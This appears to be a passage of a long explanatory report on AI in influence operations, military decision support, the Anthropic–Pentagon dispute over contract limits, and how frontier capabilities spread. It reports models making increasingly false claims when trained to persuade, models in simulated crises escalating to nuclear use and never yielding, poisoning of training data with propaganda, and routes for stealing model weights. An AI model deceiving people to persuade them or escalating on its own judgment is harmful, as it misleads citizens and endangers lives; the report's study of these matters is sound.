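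For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking to a model shifted opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a short message from it. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, while giving it personal details about the listener added less than one point on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive setup moved people by about 16 points on average. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the more persuasive they became, the more of those claims were false.

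Effects on voting are smaller where people have already made up their minds. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had Americans talk with a model before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The larger shift was about four times the effect researchers had measured for traditional political advertisements. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

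### Why persuasion is not enough

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and pay attention. Propagandists have to find an audience first, and a better model does little to help them do that.

One of Rybar's batches is close to a natural experiment. A single request to ChatGPT produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. The same model wrote both from the same instructions, but one got more than 2,600 times as many views. The largest gain in persuasiveness that Hackenburg and colleagues got from special training, 51 percent, is tiny by comparison. Six tweets are a very small sample, but it is hard to imagine that better wording could have closed the gap.

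Propaganda that reaches people may not change their attitudes or votes. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans who saw tweets from Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 election. About 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and most of these users were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the tweets and changes in attitudes or voting, though they could not study other platforms.

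In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The estimate accounts for both the cost of reaching voters and the chance of changing their minds. But they also found that ordinary campaigning is currently much easier to scale up, because few strangers want to discuss politics with a chatbot.

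That limit would matter much less to a government that controlled a chatbot people already used for other things, since it would have an audience from the start. None of the operations above worked this way, so the record so far offers little evidence about such a case. It does make OpenAI's decision to drop manipulation from its safety framework look reasonable for campaigns run by outsiders.

### RAND's Societal Warfare games

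RAND has examined a future in which an influence campaign succeeds. Its *Infinite Potential* project ran seven two-hour exercises between June 2025 and April 2026, using a method it calls "Day After AGI". The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, China runs a coordinated campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety. The conflict then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

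The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart, and could not decide quickly enough who was responsible. They thought conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak. State and local officials could face the trouble first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

Players concluded that the hostile messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. If so, removing fake accounts would address only part of the problem. RAND therefore recommends treating public trust as a national security priority, which would include retraining workers and getting credible safety commitments from AI companies.

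The game's finding is a judgment by informed players about how Americans would behave, and it does not establish what would happen. Nobody showed the messages to a real public, and unrest was written into the scenario in advance. The finding therefore deserves about as much weight as any other expert opinion.

China, or companies working for it, has tried something like the scenario's opening. In June 2026 OpenAI described accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company for provincial governments, that posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. The accounts linked to real news stories about a real grievance, but OpenAI found no meaningful spread. This suggests that a campaign needs a way to reach people as well as existing public distrust.

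OpenAI also has an interest here, because it needs data centers and some of its critics now make the same argument as Chinese trolls. It calls the debate legitimate. But confusion like that in RAND's games could also lead officials to mistake real protesters for foreign agents, giving people another reason to distrust the government.

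## What can armed forces use frontier models for?

Armed forces used AI long before frontier models existed. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), notes that in the 1980s the US Patriot and Aegis air defense systems could already fire at incoming missiles automatically once an operator switched that mode on. Frontier models add the ability to read and write ordinary language, so an officer can ask questions about a huge collection of reports without special training.

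Armed forces mostly use frontier models inside decision support systems, software that gathers military data, shows it to decision-makers and sends out their orders. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. Maven also contains older kinds of AI, such as programs that spot vehicles in satellite photographs, and news reports often don't distinguish these from the language model.

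### Sorting intelligence

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone footage than they could watch, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Maven now also draws on satellite images, intelligence reports and troop positions. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, analysts looked through images in Maven, and the data then went to Anthropic's Claude and other language models. These models helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

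Analysts still have to judge whether a report is right. This is hard because a one-page summary leaves out most of what the model read, so a superior who sees only that page can't tell if an important source was years old.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts in *AI and the Future of National Security*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government. Intelligence analysis was among the most popular military uses of AI, chosen by 61 percent. But many respondents added that a person must check the results, and one said that AI can make a good analysis better and a bad one worse.

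### Supporting targeting

To strike a target, military staff have to find it, confirm what it is, check that it isn't on the no-strike list, choose a weapon, get approval and send the order. Maven assembles the information for each step. Once a person approves a strike, Maven sends the target and the order to an artillery unit.

CSET has studied Maven most closely in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps' first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 a team of 20 was doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

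This figure is impressive, but it compares two staffs 19 years apart, and other software also improved in that time. It also provides little evidence about frontier models, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of 2022. The savings came from putting the data in one place and automating routine steps.

A smaller staff also has less time to think about each target. If a campaign strikes 1,000 targets in a day, 2,000 people on duty around the clock have a combined 48 working hours per target. Twenty people have 29 minutes, which must cover everything from finding the target to checking the result. Planners can prepare many targets in advance, so the pressure may be lower. Still, 62 percent of the practitioners in the survey put AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command among their top three military risks, more than chose any other risk.

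### Claude and Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and American officials have confirmed that the Maven Smart System played a large part. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in March that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

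Claude's role is much less certain. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told The Washington Post that Maven, working with Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. Newsmax describes a more modest role for Claude, which is to let users talk to Maven in ordinary language.

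These accounts could all be true of the combined system, but they don't establish which steps the language model carried out. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. The Pentagon has confirmed only that it used Anthropic's products and has since stopped, after a dispute over contract limits.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). News reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed.

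Outdated information also causes such mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how air planners keep separate copies of target lists in spreadsheets, so one headquarters may still list a target that another has moved to the no-strike list. A single shared list would prevent this error if somebody kept it up to date. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can make the same error faster.

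The war also shows that fast strikes do not guarantee victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the military had mostly run out of targets on its list, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that leaders confused the pace of strikes with progress toward victory.

### Drafting and comparing plans

Officers usually prepare several possible plans, called courses of action, before a commander picks one. A language model can draft these in minutes from a description of the mission, the forces and the terrain. The US Army Research Laboratory has tried this with COA-GPT, an experimental system that revises its drafts when officers comment on them. The commander still has to decide what the operation is for and how many losses it is worth. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*,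 an article from Marine Corps University, accepts AI as a tool for this work but warns against trusting neat measures of success, citing the "body count" that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara used to judge progress in Vietnam.

Air campaigns need even more planning. US forces take 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day of missions, a timeline that dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would shorten it:

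| Stage | Hours before the missions begin | What the software would do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the target list | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list for every headquarters | Decide which targets matter most |
| Choosing weapons | 48 to 18, shared with the next stage | Show which weapons, aircraft and crews are available | Plan how to attack each target |
| Assigning aircraft | 48 to 18 | Produce a full schedule in minutes | Review and adjust it for a few hours |
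| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refueling times | Approve them |

The biggest gain would come from speeding up the assignment of aircraft, which now takes 12 to 18 hours. But that stage needs scheduling algorithms like those FedEx and Amazon use for deliveries, and these are much older than frontier models. The study limits language models to narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of the orders that can be shared with allies, because they are less likely to make things up in such tasks.

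### Moving supplies

Artillery units that fire faster run out of ammunition sooner. To resupply them, planners forecast what each unit will need, find out what it has, order more and arrange a safe route. They depend on unit reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software that already holds the list of planned targets could keep a draft resupply order up to date, and a commander would decide when to send it.

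No such system existed when the study came out in July 2026, and Stanley conceded in September that the Pentagon was not good at connecting its supply data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think the main obstacle is getting the data, much of which is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. A better frontier model would not remove this obstacle. Many of the surveyed practitioners agreed that data is a tighter constraint than computing power or talent.

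### Cyber operations

In the survey, 73 percent of respondents chose cyber defense as a military opportunity, more than chose any other. Armed forces can use models to find and repair flaws in their own software, as companies do, with people testing each repair. In offensive operations, people still have to pick the target, authorize the attack and judge what else it might break. Secrecy makes it hard to know how far armed forces have taken these uses.

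### CSET's conditions for adoption

CSET favors military use of AI with conditions. Its *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and coauthors, lists three things for commanders to consider before they rely on a decision support system.

The first is scope, meaning whether people understand what the system is for. Software can predict where a missile will land, because missiles obey physical laws. It is much worse at predicting what an enemy general will do, and more computing power will not remove that uncertainty.

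CSET then asks whether the data support the system's conclusions. Wars are rare, so there are few examples to learn from, and enemies try to make the available data misleading.

A tired officer may accept a recommendation because it comes from a computer, a habit known as automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, compares two air and missile defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The Army relied more heavily on automation, while the Navy put more emphasis on human control. In 2003 Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The paper concludes that having a person in the loop is not enough protection if the organization has taught that person to trust the machine.

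CSET recommends examinations for operators, regular recertification of units, an AI safety officer in each unit, and records of every failure. These measures are sensible but take time, which is scarce when the number of users doubles in nine months.

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that decision support systems shape the available choices before a person sees them. An officer who carefully reviews ten suggested targets may never learn about an option the system left out, such as waiting. Training against automation bias would not help much, because the officer may have judged every suggestion correctly. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) similarly holds that AI does more than speed up existing procedures, because it moves part of the thinking from the staff to the machine.

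### How the models fail in military settings

Language models sometimes produce confident false statements and made-up reasons for them. Image-recognition programs can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say there are generally no tools yet that reliably warn an operator when either happens.

Models also do worse in situations unlike those they learned from. A program that learned to recognize tanks in European winters may miss them in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones. This is a serious problem for armed forces, because a new war usually differs from the training data.

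An adversary can deliberately cause errors, for instance with decoys or false radio traffic, and can try to influence what a model learns. The survey report describes work by the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found that a public web archive used to train many models held 37 English-language items from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The lab also got one of Meta's Llama models to reproduce a Russian disinformation article almost word for word. These findings show that propaganda gets into models, but not that it changes the advice they give a military staff.

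Finally, a system may pursue a goal that differs from what the commander wants. A commander who asks for as many valid targets as possible may really want the enemy to negotiate, and software that maximizes the number of targets could make that less likely. The software would be following its instructions, so testing whether it works as designed would not reveal the problem.

### Language models in simulated crises

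Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models behave when they make the decisions themselves. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all, and on each turn a model chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance.

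The 95 percent figure doesn't predict what would happen in a real crisis. The games used one researcher's scenarios and only three models, no lives were at stake, and the rules offered nuclear weapons as one option among many. The games also had no human players for comparison, so it is hard to know how unusual the models' behavior was.

For a military buyer, the study's more useful result is that GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when the game had a deadline. A buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

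Models also differ in the advice they give. In their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen of CSIS and colleagues tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama model recommended escalation more readily than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. All seven are now old, but a military that changes suppliers should expect somewhat different advice and test for it.

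Few practitioners want a model in the position Payne gave it. In the survey, 96 percent said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that a model drafting options for a president's advisers favors force in ways they don't notice.

### RAND on the future battlefield

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette and six colleagues, examines how AI might affect the balance between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offense and defense.

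ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains the argument about quantity with an imaginary battle between 300 excellent jets and 950 cheap drones. Each jet is nine times as deadly as a drone. Lanchester's square law, a formula from the First World War era, measures a force's strength as the quality of its units times the square of their number:

- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
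- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win because three times as many aircraft make up for a ninefold difference in quality. AI makes this affordable, since a drone that flies itself needs no cockpit and no pilot with years of training. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. A drone force three times as large would therefore cost about 64 percent as much as the J-20 force.

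The formula assumes that every aircraft can attack any enemy aircraft throughout the battle, so jets that can hit the drones from beyond the drones' range would do much better than the formula predicts.

Burdette and colleagues think that AI may help militaries hide at least as much as it helps their enemies find them, even though it can search through so many images. A military could use AI to coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. The enemy would then have to combine thousands of conflicting clues, a problem that can become too large for any computer to solve in time. If Burdette and colleagues are right, Maven's pace against Iran is a poor guide to a war with China, which has the resources for far more deception.

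They also expect the present style of command to survive. Senior officers would continue to set goals and leave local units to decide how to reach them, because units at the front know things that headquarters does not. AI helps both levels but doesn't remove this difference in knowledge.

The analysis rests on history and mathematical models, so it is best read as possibilities to test. Most of it concerns robots and sensors. Frontier models would mainly plan deceptions and help each level of command use the information it has.

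### What China's armed forces want

*China's Military AI Wish List* (CSET, 2026), by Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, examined procurement by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and found sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. This fits the competition between hiding and finding that RAND describes, since US forces in the Pacific depend on those ships and satellites.

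A request for a system doesn't prove that the PLA has one or that it works. In an earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick found that Chinese defense experts shared many of the worries of American experts, including poor data and systems that commanders could not trust.

China also has less recent experience of war to collect data from, though it may be getting some data from Russia. In July 2026, The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde described a proposed exchange of Russian combat data from Ukraine for Chinese AI technology. Ukrainian intelligence says the exchange has already improved a drone that Russia is using.

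### What developers offer defense customers

Developers sell armed forces much the same models they sell everyone else, adapted to run on secure networks. The Pentagon's general platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. The platform first offered Google's Gemini, and at the end of August the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. It had approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

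Classified work requires separate agreements, which the Pentagon signed in May with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computers that the models run on. Nvidia offers open models that the military can inspect, alter and use to build agents. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that new suppliers say they can now get onto classified networks in under three months, down from 18 months or more.

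Secure computing power is still scarce. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data center, and it has asked Congress to pay for data centers of its own.

Replacing a supplier is difficult as well. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy its models on classified government networks. In February the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove them, but it missed the deadline by more than a month. Kahn, the CSET researcher who studied automation bias, told the BBC that such systems are not "plug and play" and can be hard to remove once they are part of other software, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

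## Who sets the limits on military use?

A developer can limit how a military uses its model by writing restrictions into the contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Between 2024 and 2026 the leading developers gave up most of their contractual restrictions, and Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over the two that Anthropic kept.

### From avoiding military work to seeking it

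Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted the phrase, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. By the end of the year it was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones. Meta had barred military uses of its Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Llama is open-weight, so Meta can't monitor how they use it.

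In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them protect national security.

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision.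 The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with those limits in force.

### How the dispute unfolded

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

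For three months, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft language while both sides also argued in public. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At a February 24 meeting with Amodei, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is dangerous, while using the Act implies that the government cannot do without it.

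Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal determination followed on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

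### What the designation does

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring contractors. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
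| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |
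| Present effect | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

The designation still in force does not stop a defense contractor from using Claude for other customers. A company that builds radars for the Pentagon may not use Claude in that work, but it can still use Claude to write advertisements for its civilian products. Shared systems, such as accounting software that contains Claude and handles both kinds of business, are harder to classify. Some contractors will probably drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, according to the National Law Review. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that other federal agencies may still buy from Anthropic.

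The government's lawyers conceded in California that Hegseth's broader ban on doing any business with Anthropic had no legal basis. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The Pentagon's original justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is installed, and the government did not rebut this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, replied that many defense software suppliers could do the same. She found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would, and said that openly insisting on a contract term is not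 sabotage.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could itself count as "manipulating" it, so the court did not need to find a risk of sabotage. The question, he wrote, was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his concern that a critical defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

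Anthropic can't control a model once it is installed, but that doesn't fully resolve this concern, since the company trains the model before delivering it. Still, the evidence that Claude would fail the armed forces is thin. The refusals discussed in the California ruling involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

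Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She argued that Congress was worried about hostile or deceptive conduct, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the secretary's terms or risk being labeled a national security threat. The National Law Review similarly argues that, under this reading, a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might be a supply chain risk.

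The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements. Lin found that it had, because Michael complained in his memo about the company's conduct in the press and the measures came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Katsas thought the contract dispute was the cause, since the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through the company's years of advocacy for AI safety.

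Michael's friendly email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, but it is consistent with a dispute over a single contract term. Such a dispute does not explain Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business. Only the California court was considering that attempt, so the evidence of retaliation was stronger in Lin's case than in Katsas's.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The two sides have not announced a settlement.

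### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the designation and published parts of it. The agreement permits "all lawful purposes" but has clauses on both subjects Anthropic cared about. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

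This clause forbids less than Anthropic's exception. Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons even if the law allowed them. OpenAI ruled them out only where another rule already requires human control, so the clause allows a weapon to fire without a person's approval if the existing rules do. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by changing its policy.

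The two companies are closer on surveillance. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence saying that its models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon agreed that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. As written, the sentence meets much of Anthropic's concern, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for information about Americans that an agency collects while looking for something else. The sentence also begins by tying the limit to applicable law, which leaves its scope open to legal dispute.

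OpenAI also kept control of its technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed these as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that leaked in March. If the safeguards work, however, they will sometimes stop the model from doing what a government user asks. The D.C. Circuit has since treated that ability as a supply chain risk in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's position may therefore depend more on its good relations with the Pentagon than on any legal difference.

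The Information reported in April that Google's classified agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly adds that the model should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, so the added language is closer to a statement of intent than a restriction. xAI accepted "all lawful use" in February, Axios reported, and has not published its contract.

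### The argument for the Pentagon

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of an AI company. The Pentagon argues that if a use of force is lawful, the people who answer for it should decide whether to go ahead. Michael said after the September ruling that troops would sleep better knowing that no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

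Limits are also hard to apply in practice, because terms such as "mass surveillance" and "fully autonomous" have unclear boundaries and somebody has to interpret them when a case comes up. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a supplier's lawyers. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The offer was presumably meant to be helpful, but it made the company sound like part of the chain of command. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a system built from ten suppliers' products would be subject to all ten lists.

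Kahn of CSET noted that the Pentagon can't switch suppliers quickly. This made Amodei's offer to help with a transition less useful in an emergency than it might seem, and gave the Pentagon good reason to settle the terms before it became more dependent on Claude.

All this is a strong case for refusing to buy from Anthropic but a weaker one for the designation, because the Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier, as Lin emphasized. The D.C. Circuit accepted the designation partly because it allowed a "clean break" from a product already in many systems and in contractors' work.

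### The argument for Anthropic

Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions. He says his exceptions concern "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He argues that today's models are not reliable enough to choose whom to kill without a person checking. Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails, and manufacturers routinely tell buyers what a product can't safely do.

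The Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons itself and would not field one that failed. If so, Anthropic's exception would restrict the Pentagon very little for now. The reliability argument would also no longer apply if a model made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

The surveillance argument gets stronger as models improve. In an email to Michael, Amodei wrote that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that lawmakers did not foresee. US agencies generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of a customer's movements. But some have bought similar location data from commercial brokers without one, on the view that they don't need a warrant for data anyone can buy.

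Until recently, reading such data took so much labor that most people were protected. If an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's records into a profile, profiling 260 million American adults would take about 130,000 analysts a year. At $1 per million tokens, the price of OpenAI's Terra, a model could read 50,000 tokens about each adult for 5 cents, or $13 million in all. Buying the data and writing up the profiles would cost extra, but the total would still be small for a government.

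A contract that permits every lawful use protects Americans only as well as the law does, and here the law has a large gap. Congress could close it, which would be better than leaving the matter to a supplier's terms of service. Anthropic's exception would bind only its own customers, so an agency that wanted to profile Americans could use another model.

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

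Research from CSET and RAND raises two difficulties for Anthropic's exception on weapons. The exception would not have covered an officer who has the automation bias CSET describes and so approves every target Claude suggests. The exception could also weaken the large drone forces that RAND considers promising. If each drone needs a person's approval to fire, an enemy could disable the whole force by jamming its radio links.

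### Rules on human control

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

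The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A ship's defenses against a wave of missiles may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, so the necessary judgment may be deciding when to switch the system on. The phrase does not always require a person to approve each target, so OpenAI's clause may exclude very little.

Before the Pentagon develops a new autonomous weapon, the directive generally requires approval from three senior officials, including the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael holds. A second review comes before the weapon enters service. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to interfere with it. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Because the directive is only department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

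No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the ordinary laws of war apply to them. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

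## How fast do frontier capabilities spread?

A developer's limits, whether in a contract or in the model's training, bind only people who use that developer's model. Anyone with a comparable model from elsewhere can ignore them, and there are four ways to get one. A thief can copy a model's weights. A rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation. A developer can release an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Another company can reach the same level through its own research.

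### Stealing the weights

Weights are worth stealing because a thief pays only to run the model, which costs far less than training it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a stolen model.

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at the weights. Some are ordinary, such as cracking a password. Others include bribing an employee, planting a spy among the job applicants and breaking in with guns. RAND then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop:

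| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers and off employees' own devices |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Employees reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
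| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no connection to the outside |

Each level includes the measures below it. Levels 3, 4 and 5 also require two, four and eight independent layers of security, because a state may know of flaws that nobody else has found.

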